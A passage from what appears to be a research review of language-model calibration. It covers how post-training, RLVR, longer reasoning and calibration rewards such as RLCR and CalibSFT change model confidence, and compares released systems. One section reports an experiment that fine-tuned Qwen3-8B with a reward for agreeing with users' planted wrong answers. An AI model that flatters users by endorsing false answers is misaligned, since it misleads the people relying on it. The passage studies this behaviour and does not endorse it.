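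The base and post-trained models probably disagree more often on hard questions, since a small change can reverse a preference of 35% to 30% but not one of 95% to 2%. If so, the base model is least useful as a guide on hard questions. Luo and colleagues didn't measure difficulty to test this.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

An assistant's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests six post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers showed each model an MMLU question with an answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. They placed the answer either in the model's own part of the conversation or in the user's.

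The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages, and 27 when the models chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of about 8, 11 and 22 points.

The researchers tested all four options of each question in turn, so three quarters of the answers attributed to the model were wrong. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were attributed to the model and between 135% and 243% when they were attributed to the user. Attributing answers to the user therefore reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

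A model might behave differently with answers it would actually have chosen. But the bias also appeared in tests without lettered options, where stated percentages averaged 10 points higher for the model's own answers on GSM8K, 8 points on TruthfulQA, and 17 points on an open-ended version of MMLU.

The bias didn't change consistently with model size. For stated percentages on the original MMLU test, it fell from 8 points to 2 between the smaller and larger Llama models, but rose from 20 to 35 in Qwen3 and from 12 to 32 in Gemma 3. For P(True), it was smaller in the larger model in each of the three families.

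A user can reduce the problem by presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it and then asking the model for its confidence in that answer. This needs no retraining and improved calibration on average. But because it works by lowering confidence, it could make a model underconfident on questions it usually gets right. The study doesn't report the effect separately for easy and hard questions.

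The conversation format explains only a small part of the damage from post-training, so most of it must come from changes in the models themselves. The same researchers also ran the post-trained models without the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Compared with the base models, average ECE in the chosen answers was 0.131 higher without the markers and 0.158 higher with them.

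### Weak effects and lost discrimination

Post-training does not always make calibration clearly worse. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to agree with users who were wrong. A response earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and could earn up to 0.5 more for language that sounded certain. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38).

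This is weak evidence that such rewards are harmless. The training was short, and the supposed base model seems to have already been instruction-tuned, since it corrected the planted error in two of three sample conversations before the experiment began. The reward also applied to the wording of whole responses, while Sahoo measured the probabilities of single letters on questions with no planted answer. Training could change the wording without much effect on those probabilities.

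Sahoo then used 200 questions to fit a correction that is more flexible than a temperature and can also change which option is most probable. ECE fell to 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for a model fine-tuned on correct trivia answers. The model with no extra training had a higher ECE than either after the same correction, 0.060, so the results don't show lasting damage from the reward, although Sahoo interprets the difference between the first two models as a lasting effect of it.

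In another case, calibration improved while the confidence became less useful. Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version with additional RLHF, on 200 SimpleQA questions. They used the share of 16 samples that agreed as the confidence. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is chance level. (Their calibration error squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so the figures aren't ordinary ECE values.)

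A developer who looked only at calibration would count this as progress, but Nemotron's confidence no longer helped to identify its wrong answers. The size of that loss is uncertain because the sample is small and Llama's score was not far above chance. If 40 of the 200 answers were right and each question counted once, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.05.

The evidence of lost discrimination is stronger for a smaller model. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions.

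They recovered about half of the loss by spreading the 12 samples over six wordings of the question. The chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 and 0.731, while the base model's hardly changed. This suggests that the chat model's answers depended more on the exact wording, so repeated samples from one prompt made it look more confident than it was. A single temperature would do little to fix this, because it mostly preserves the order of the confidences, and AUROC depends only on that order.

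### Whether the damage shrinks with size

We need base and post-trained versions of the same models at more than one size to test whether post-training undoes the benefit of scale. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* provides six such pairs, tested on all of MMLU. The table uses token probabilities, with the post-trained models in their normal chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | ECE as a share of error rate, post-trained |
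| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.066 | 0.167 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.057 | 0.109 | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.043 | 0.242 | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.040 | 0.137 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.062 | 0.421 | 101% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.103 | 0.245 | 96% |

Post-training raised ECE less in the larger model of every family, which widened the larger models' calibration advantage over the smaller ones. But even in the larger models, it raised ECE by far more than the extra size had lowered it, so every large post-trained model had a higher ECE than the small base model from the same family.

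The last column divides ECE by the error rate, which is the maximum possible overconfidence, so a model that is always 100% confident scores 100%. The two Llama models have almost the same score, and the other two pairs differ by only 5 to 7 points. The larger post-trained models therefore had lower ECE mainly because they made fewer mistakes. Both Gemma models scored close to 100%, which means they gave nearly all their answers, right or wrong, a confidence near 100%.

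This calculation assumes the ECE values cover only each model's chosen answer. The paper says they cover all four options, but by that measure a model with Gemma 3 4B's accuracy that was always 100% confident would have an ECE of 0.21, half the reported figure.

When the researchers asked the models for their confidence in each option, the size pattern reversed in two families. The table shows how much ECE rose after post-training.

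| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Confidence phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.04 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.05 | +0.20 | +0.13 |
| Qwen3 30B | +0.06 | +0.27 | +0.21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.63 | +0.26 | +0.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.28 | +0.16 | +0.12 |

With all three methods, post-training worsened calibration more in the larger Llama and Qwen3 models than in the smaller ones, but less in the larger Gemma model. Here the models judged every option of every question, so exactly a quarter of the answers were right regardless of model size, and a larger model couldn't improve its ECE by choosing better answers. The larger models' smaller loss of calibration in the first table may therefore have come from their higher accuracy rather than from resistance to overconfidence.

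Another weakness of the comparison between the Qwen3 models is that the 30-billion-parameter version isn't larger than the 4-billion version in every sense. It has more room to store knowledge, but it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fewer than the 4-billion version uses.

Luo and colleagues tested three sizes of post-trained Qwen2.5 on MMLU. ECE was 0.207 at 7 billion parameters and 0.113 at 32 billion. For 14 billion, they report 0.167 in one table and 0.238 in another. The second value and its margin of error are identical to those for Gemma 3 27B, so it is probably a copying error. If so, ECE fell steadily with size. They don't report the base models' ECE or any accuracies, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from fewer wrong answers.

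Nakkiran and colleagues study the widest range of base and post-trained pairs, across four datasets. Their main results combine all the model sizes, but the appendix has a reliability diagram for every experiment, so readers can compare sizes on SimpleQA as well as on the easier datasets.

### Whether the damage is greater on hard questions

None of these studies measures how much overconfidence post-training adds at different levels of difficulty and in models of different sizes. For a given model and level of difficulty, that quantity is

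added overconfidence = (confidence − accuracy) after − (confidence − accuracy) before

Without the second term, a hard-easy effect in an assistant could simply come from its base model.

The closest evidence on difficulty comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested two Llama 2 Chat models but not their base versions. Without correction, the larger model's ECE was 7 points lower on TriviaQA but only 2 points lower on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 9 points higher on TriviaQA and 5 points higher on TruthfulQA. Size therefore helped less on TruthfulQA, the harder set, where ECE was about three quarters of the error rate in both models. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' comparisons of Llama 3 assistants, in which the larger model was barely better calibrated on questions that were hard for both.

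The table lists what each of the main comparisons covers.

| Study | Versions with reported results | Sizes in a family | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | Base and post-trained | Two | MMLU as a whole |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Base and post-trained | Several, combined in the main results | Four whole datasets |
| Cox and colleagues | Base and post-trained | One | Two whole datasets |
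| Luo and colleagues | Mainly post-trained | Three | MMLU as a whole |
| Xie and colleagues | Post-trained | Two | Three whole datasets |

The largest gap is the lack of a study comparing base and post-trained pairs, at several sizes, on the same questions sorted by an independent measure of difficulty. Stated confidence also needs more study because users see it, and the existing comparison across sizes covers only MMLU as a whole. It is also unclear which stage of post-training affects calibration most at each size. The Mistral comparison described earlier separates supervised fine-tuning from preference training, but only at 7 billion parameters.

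Open models such as Olmo 3, whose developers publish every stage of training, make much of this possible. MMLU would be a reasonable benchmark to start with.

Such an experiment could also help explain why post-training damages calibration. If post-training mainly sharpens the base model's probabilities, the added overconfidence should be greatest on questions of medium difficulty and nearly vanish where the base model was guessing. If it mainly rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct, the added overconfidence should keep growing as questions get harder.

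## What training and prompting models to reason does to calibration

Developers usually train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. The model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confidently it states the answer.

In GRPO, a common form of RLVR, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

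score = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR therefore gives no direct signal on the problems hardest for the model, so any change in its confidence on them must carry over from easier ones.

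### Confidence during training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that models were already badly calibrated before this kind of training, with every model they tested having an ECE above 0.3 on problems from the 2023 and 2024 AMC mathematics competitions. They then turned off the built-in reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, and used GRPO to train it on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%.

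The paper describes this as worsening overconfidence, but accuracy also rose, and ECE fell on all five test sets. The table shows results for the model's stated confidence. AIME is harder than the AMC, and MATH-500 is the easiest set here.

| Test | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ECE, before | ECE, after | ECE as a share of error rate, before | ECE as a share of error rate, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
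| MATH-500 | 83% | 88% | 0.115 | 0.105 | 67% | 88% |
| AMC 2023 | 62% | 72% | 0.370 | 0.277 | 97% | 99% |
| AMC 2024 | 43% | 59% | 0.492 | 0.370 | 87% | 90% |
| AIME 2024 | 26% | 40% | 0.534 | 0.515 | 72% | 86% |
| AIME 2025 | 18% | 28% | 0.665 | 0.593 | 81% | 83% |

A model that is always 100% confident scores 100% in the last two columns. The falling ECE and the rising share are both consistent with a model that was right more often but also stated near-certainty more often. The stated confidence also became less useful for spotting errors, with the average AUROC falling from 0.609 to 0.532, close to chance.

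The paper's evidence that overconfidence worsened is an increase in a variant of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. With token probabilities, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the printed formula, it cannot exceed ECE, which was 0.248 after training, so the researchers must have calculated it differently. With stated confidence, even this measure fell.

Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B. After training, it and the smaller model were about equally accurate on AIME 2024 (42% and 43%) and had the same ECE, 0.37. On AIME 2025, the larger model was more accurate (38% compared with 29%) and had a lower ECE (0.31 compared with 0.47). This comparison assumes that both sets of results use token probabilities. Each exam has only 30 problems, but the pattern matches the earlier comparisons of Llama 3 models, in which size improved calibration where it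 improved accuracy.

### Confidence on other kinds of question

RLVR seems to harm calibration more on questions unlike those in the training data. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers, then tested their stated confidence on other subjects too.

| Questions | Size | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
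| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 7B | 76% | 79% | 0.208 | 0.211 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 75% | 83% | 0.137 | 0.162 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63% | 65% | 0.276 | 0.317 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 53% | 57% | 0.298 | 0.418 |
| GPQA | 7B | 36% | 39% | 0.419 | 0.609 |
| GPQA | 30B | 54% | 60% | 0.248 | 0.400 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5% | 5% | 0.720 | 0.789 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 4% | 5% | 0.887 | 0.942 |

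ECE rose in all eight comparisons. After training, the larger model's ECE was almost equal to its error rate on every set, which means it stated nearly 100% confidence whatever the question. The largest increases were on GPQA, a set of expert science questions, although SimpleQA was much harder for both models. The larger model had little room to become more overconfident on SimpleQA. The two models have different architectures, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

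Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar split when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 59% to 64% and ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.315. Across eight benchmarks of general reasoning and factual knowledge, accuracy fell from 45% to 44% and ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515.

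A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts, stating 90% confidence when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 84%, so it is overconfident by 44 points. If training favours the correct attempts until they make up half, average confidence rises to 85% and overconfidence falls to 35 points.

Ma and colleagues offer a proof that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration whenever a model is overconfident and tends to be more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed, so it leaves out that rising accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. Overconfidence can therefore fall even as confidence rises. Calibration probably suffers when confidence also rises on questions where the model is no more accurate than before.

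### Longer reasoning without further training

Users can also ask an existing model to reason for longer. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that this can make a model more overconfident, because the first few words of its reasoning commit it to an answer and the rest adds support for that answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions on topics such as counting and logic. They used four prompts, ranging from a request for a direct answer to a request for a full solution that tried several approaches and checked the work.

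The paper reports an ECE of 0.044 for direct answers, 0.104 with two or three sentences of reasoning, 0.050 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.015 with the most reasoning. These values cannot be right, because ECE can't be smaller than average overconfidence, and the paper also reports that the model was overconfident by 49 points when it answered directly and by 25 points with the most reasoning.

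The overconfidence figures suggest the opposite of what the paper argues. Accuracy rose from 46% with direct answers to 74% with the longest reasoning, while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%, so overconfidence fell from about 49 points to 24. This evidence is weak because only 42% of all responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence, and the excluded responses may be the ones that hedged. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was overconfident by 16 points, but the researchers tested it only on direct answers.

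The smaller model was still 25 points overconfident even with the longest reasoning. Some errors also remained after brief reasoning. On one logic question, the model gave the same wrong answer with 100% confidence whether it answered immediately or after a few sentences of reasoning.

### Confidence before and after solving

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) studied reasoning by asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they worked on a problem. Each model first estimated its chance of solving the problem, then worked through it step by step, and finally judged its own answer. The questions included trivia, mathematics, logic puzzles, and 201 questions about local news from the Indian state of Maharashtra, written in Marathi by native speakers.

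| Questions | GPT-5.4, ECE before | GPT-5.4, ECE after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.341 | 0.472 |
| Local Marathi facts | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Models were usually better calibrated after solving a problem than before. The clear exception was Claude on the logic puzzles, where ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Kale suggests that writing out reasoning can create false certainty. But the study limited each response to 450 tokens, which may have cut some puzzle solutions short, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length.

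The local questions test facts that models have rarely seen. Translating the trivia questions into Marathi changed calibration very little, so the high ECE on local facts probably comes more from missing knowledge than from the language. Solving first reduced ECE in both models, but AUROC was still only about 0.6, so confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were right.

Kale also had annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. When the models had invented facts, their average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. Their confidence was lowest when the mistake was in the reasoning. This suggests that working through a problem exposes weak reasoning more readily than missing facts.

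### Why the results conflict

Reasoning sometimes goes with much better calibration. In LifeEval, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty far better than chat models. Other results are worse, and the type of task doesn't fully explain why. On the same logic puzzles, with the same prompts, GPT-5.4's calibration improved and Claude's worsened. Solving first helped on local facts but not on ordinary trivia, although both depend on recall.

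The choice of confidence signal explains some of the conflict. When base models reason step by step, their sampling confidence can be too low, whereas the stated confidence of the reasoning models described here is usually too high. But the choice of signal can't explain why RLVR raised ECE in one study and lowered it in another. Ma and colleagues found that ECE fell whether they used token probabilities or stated confidence, while Finlay and colleagues found that the calibration of stated confidence got worse.

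More of the evidence fits the idea that calibration depends on whether difficulty is visible in the question. This could explain why Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, was much better calibrated on LifeEval than on the logic puzzles that Michael and colleagues used. However, no study here varies visibility while holding the rest of the task constant, and changes in accuracy also affect calibration.

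### Rewarding honest confidence

Since RLVR ignores confidence, an obvious remedy is to include confidence in the reward. Mehul Damani and coauthors introduced a method for this in 2025, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence c with each answer and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the ordinary reward, and the second is a Brier penalty. A right answer therefore earns 2c − c² and a wrong one loses c². Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use the same reward in this form.

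If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is 2qc − c². As with the Brier score alone, the best choice of c is q.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward if the chance is 60% | Expected reward if the chance is 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.24 | −0.33 |

Ordinary RLVR would give an expected reward of 0.60 in every row of the middle column and 0.30 in every row of the last. Under RLCR, claiming 95% confidence reduces the expected reward far more on the harder question, because 95% is further from the model's actual chance of being correct.

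The model also still gains from better answers, because an honest model's expected reward is q², where q is its chance of being right. With the Brier penalty alone, it could get a perfect score of zero by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence, while a model that tried to answer correctly and honestly reported a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. For this reason, Finlay and colleagues keep a reward for accuracy in their method.

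RLCR greatly improves calibration. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's average ECE on their five mathematics sets was 0.139 with RLCR and 0.372 with ordinary GRPO. On AIME 2024, ECE was 0.224 with RLCR and 0.515 with GRPO, but accuracy was also lower with RLCR, at 33% compared with 40%. Across Wang and colleagues' eight mathematics benchmarks, however, average accuracy was 65% with RLCR and 64% with ordinary RLVR.

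RLCR also improved Qwen3-14B's calibration, but only to the same average ECE as the smaller model, about 0.14 on the five sets. Qwen3-14B was slightly more accurate. On factual questions, Guo and colleagues reduced another model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy stayed near 35%.

### The hard-easy effect after calibration training

Models trained with RLCR can still show a hard-easy effect. In Wang and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR was underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident on AIME 2026 and MinervaMath, a set of quantitative problems. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

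Wang and colleagues trace this to the narrow range of confidence levels that models output before reinforcement learning. In three models, including Qwen3-8B, fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%, and the confidence levels for wrong answers also clustered at high values. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. If a model outputs 30% confidence in one response out of 100, that value will appear in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts, so the model has few chances to learn when 30% is the right confidence.

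Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR. The researchers sample 50 answers to each training problem and give each answer a target confidence:

target = 0.5 × share of the 50 answers that are right + 0.5 × z

For a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, right answers get a confidence target of 70% and wrong answers get 20%. The average target is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which matches the model's success rate. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model practises stating low and middling confidence as well as high. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples, but learns to reason only from those with right answers.

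The table compares RLCR with and without this extra stage. ECE is in percent here, so 12.00% is the same as 0.120.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, with CalibSFT | ECE, RLCR | ECE, with CalibSFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 91% | 90% | 7.53% | 3.89% |
| OlympiadBench | 63% | 63% | 8.48% | 9.25% |
| MinervaMath | 52% | 52% | 23.05% | 12.00% |
| AIME 2026 | 48% | 53% | 23.19% | 12.04% |
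| AIME 2025 | 43% | 48% | 23.06% | 14.28% |
| WebQuestions | 25% | 25% | 56.11% | 36.33% |
| PopQA | 21% | 21% | 47.90% | 32.22% |

CalibSFT reduced underconfidence on MATH-500 and overconfidence on MinervaMath and AIME 2026. Accuracy hardly changed on MinervaMath, so the improvement there must have come from the stated confidence. On AIME 2026, accuracy rose by 5 points, which may account for part of the 11-point fall in ECE.

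Calibration error was still considerable on the hardest questions. ECE was 14.28% on AIME 2025, the mathematics set with the lowest accuracy, and 32.22% on PopQA, the factual set with the lowest accuracy. All the training problems were mathematical, so the model was not trained to estimate whether its answers to factual questions were correct.

AIME 2026 and MinervaMath also show that two equally hard sets can differ in how well a model recognises its mistakes. With RLCR alone, accuracy and ECE were similar on both, but AUROC was 0.94 on AIME 2026 and 0.62 on MinervaMath. The model's confidence on AIME 2026 was too high overall, but it was usually higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. This was true much less consistently on MinervaMath.

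CalibSFT also improved calibration in Gemma4-E2B, a smaller model from a different family. Its ECE on MinervaMath fell from 30.34% to 12.74%, and its average ECE over six benchmarks fell from 23.41% to 12.49%. But Wang and colleagues did not train two sizes from the same family, so their results can't show whether the benefit grows or shrinks with size.

### Separate estimates for the question and the answer

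A model that states its confidence before reasoning can base it only on how hard the question looks, but after reasoning it can also draw on the solution. Finlay and colleagues therefore propose CALIBER, which trains a model to state its confidence at both points. The target for the first is the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and for the second, whether the particular answer is right. Swapping the two targets raised ECE on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA at both model sizes.

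The evaluation uses the second estimate. On the mathematics test, CALIBER's ECE was 0.028 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.022 for the 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.092 and 0.029 for RLCR. On GPQA, CALIBER's ECE was 0.093 for the smaller model and 0.025 for the larger one.

One of the comparison methods, which trains the model to state its confidence only before reasoning, shows that a good average can be misleading. The 30-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE of 0.023 on the mathematics test, where it was right 83% of the time, but its AUROC was 0.508, close to chance. It seems to have stated roughly the same confidence on every problem. On SimpleQA, where it was right 5% of the time, its ECE was 0.756, so it was still stating about 80% confidence.

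CALIBER did better on SimpleQA, but its calibration errors there were still large. ECE was 0.296 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.399 for the 30-billion one. Both models were right only 5% of the time, so their average confidence must have been about 35% and 45%. The larger model was better calibrated on mathematics and GPQA, but it was more overconfident on the hardest questions, before and after the training.

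## Comparisons of released systems on easy and hard benchmarks

Comparisons of released systems cannot isolate the effect of model size, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose how large their leading models are, and training data, post-training and reasoning effort also differ between systems. The comparisons are useful because they cover a very wide range of difficulty, from school arithmetic that almost every current model can do to questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the best models.

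### Medical exams and short factual questions

The early results were favourable. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, using the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Among answers with an average probability of about 96%, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 55%.

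When GPT-3.5 was nearly certain of an answer, it was about as accurate as it was overall, which was between 49% and 59% depending on the exam and the prompt. GPT-4 got 84% to 87% right overall, and its error rate at 96% confidence was about half its overall error rate. This was the released GPT-4, and however much post-training had worsened its calibration, its confidence was still far more reliable than GPT-3.5's.

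The exam was hard for GPT-3.5 and fairly easy for GPT-4, so the comparison is weak evidence of GPT-4's calibration on questions it finds hard. The exam does include some of these, because about one question in seven refers to a photograph, graph or chart that the researchers did not pass to the models. GPT-4 got 68% to 80% of these right, compared with 86% to 90% of the others. The published calibration curve combines both kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4's confidence fell when the image was missing.

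SimpleQA is a better test because its questions were hard for the larger models too. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, and o1-preview better than o1-mini, whether they measured confidence by what the model stated or by how often it gave the same answer in 100 attempts. The two larger models answered 38% and 43% of the questions correctly, and the two smaller ones between 8% and 9%.

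When asked for their confidence as a percentage, all four models overstated it. When questions were sampled repeatedly, o1-preview's most common answers were correct about as often as their frequency implied. This may make o1-preview look slightly better calibrated than it is, because text matching would count the same date in two formats as two answers, lowering the measured confidence.

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on SimpleQA in its original form and again with four answer options, one of them correct.

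| Model | Accuracy, no options | ECE, no options | Accuracy, with options | ECE, with options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0.810 | 44% | 0.361 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 0.799 | 45% | 0.367 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5% | 0.799 | 46% | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 0.750 | 47% | 0.320 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 0.612 | 65% | 0.165 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0.450 | 73% | 0.037 |

Chhikara concludes that larger models are better calibrated overall. When questions come without answer options, most of this advantage comes from higher accuracy. From Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, accuracy rises by 30 points and ECE falls by 36 points, so lower confidence accounts for only about 6 points of the fall.

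A model's average confidence can be at most its accuracy plus its ECE. For the six models, that limit is between 77% and 82% with answer options and between 80% and 86% without them. Without options, actual confidence was probably close to the limit, because nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence. Providing options raised accuracy by 38 to 45 points, but average confidence seems to have stayed level or fallen slightly. GPT-4o's low ECE of 0.037 with options may therefore come from a test whose difficulty happened to match its usual confidence.

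The benefit of size also varied with the type of question. Without answer options, GPT-4o's ECE was lower than GPT-4o-mini's by 38 points on questions about places, 36 on dates, 25 on people and 20 on numbers. The gap was smaller on people, which Chhikara found to be the hardest type, than on places, where models did comparatively well.

Chhikara also concludes that wrong options distract larger models more, but the counts suggest the opposite. Adding options can turn a right answer wrong only if the model had it right without them. This happened to 137 of GPT-4o's roughly 1,520 right answers (9%) and 109 of GPT-4o-mini's roughly 366 (30%).

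### Predicting success before starting

In those tests, the models rated answers they had already produced. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead asked models for their chance of success before they attempted a task. The first experiment used 1,140 Python programming tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. They turned off reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before reporting its confidence.

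Every model overestimated its success rate. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC tended to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. Llama is the only one of the three families with disclosed sizes, so the best evidence here on size shows no trend. Despite the improvement among the Claude models, most of them had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models.

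A second experiment removed the advantage that stronger models get from being right more often. Each model was offered nine tasks in a row. It earned $1 for each task it accepted and solved, and lost $1 for each it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

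All the models estimated their average chance of success at above 50%, even after seeing several of their own failures. But the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more offers and made considerably more money, although they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

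In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on real software problems and estimated their chance of success after each step. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident as it worked. The Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail.

Models that solved more of the software problems were usually no better at predicting which ones they would solve. The reasoning models were no better at this than the others, and were sometimes worse.

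### Forecasts and numerical estimates

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events. All the questions resolved after October 1, 2025, so the models could not have memorized the outcomes. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, which ran at its highest reasoning setting. Nel takes this as evidence that more reasoning harms calibration.

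The prompt probably caused much of that difference. It asked each model for an answer and then for its confidence that the correct answer was "yes". A model that answers "no" and is 95% sure should write 5. It could easily write 95, its confidence in "no", and the scoring would then treat it as 95% sure of "yes".

GPT-5.2 seems to have done this almost every time. It answered "yes" to 69 questions but gave "yes" a probability of at least 50% on 299. Three other models show the same conflict to a lesser degree.

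| Model | Answered "yes" | Put "yes" at 50% or more | ECE | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 |

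The average confidence in the table avoids most of the problem, because it counts a 5% chance of "yes" as 95% confidence in "no". By this measure every model was still overconfident, but GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst. Claude's overconfidence of 4.5 points, measured on 300 questions, is less than two standard errors from zero.

Even when the models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. These questions are hard because the future is uncertain, and the study does not sort them by how uncertain their outcomes were.

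Hobor and colleagues found that larger models' 95% ranges contained the truth more often than smaller models' ranges did, but still far less than 95% of the time. They also tested the effect of reasoning by running nine reasoning models at up to three levels of effort. Across the models, higher effort produced wider ranges but did not significantly increase the share that contained the truth.

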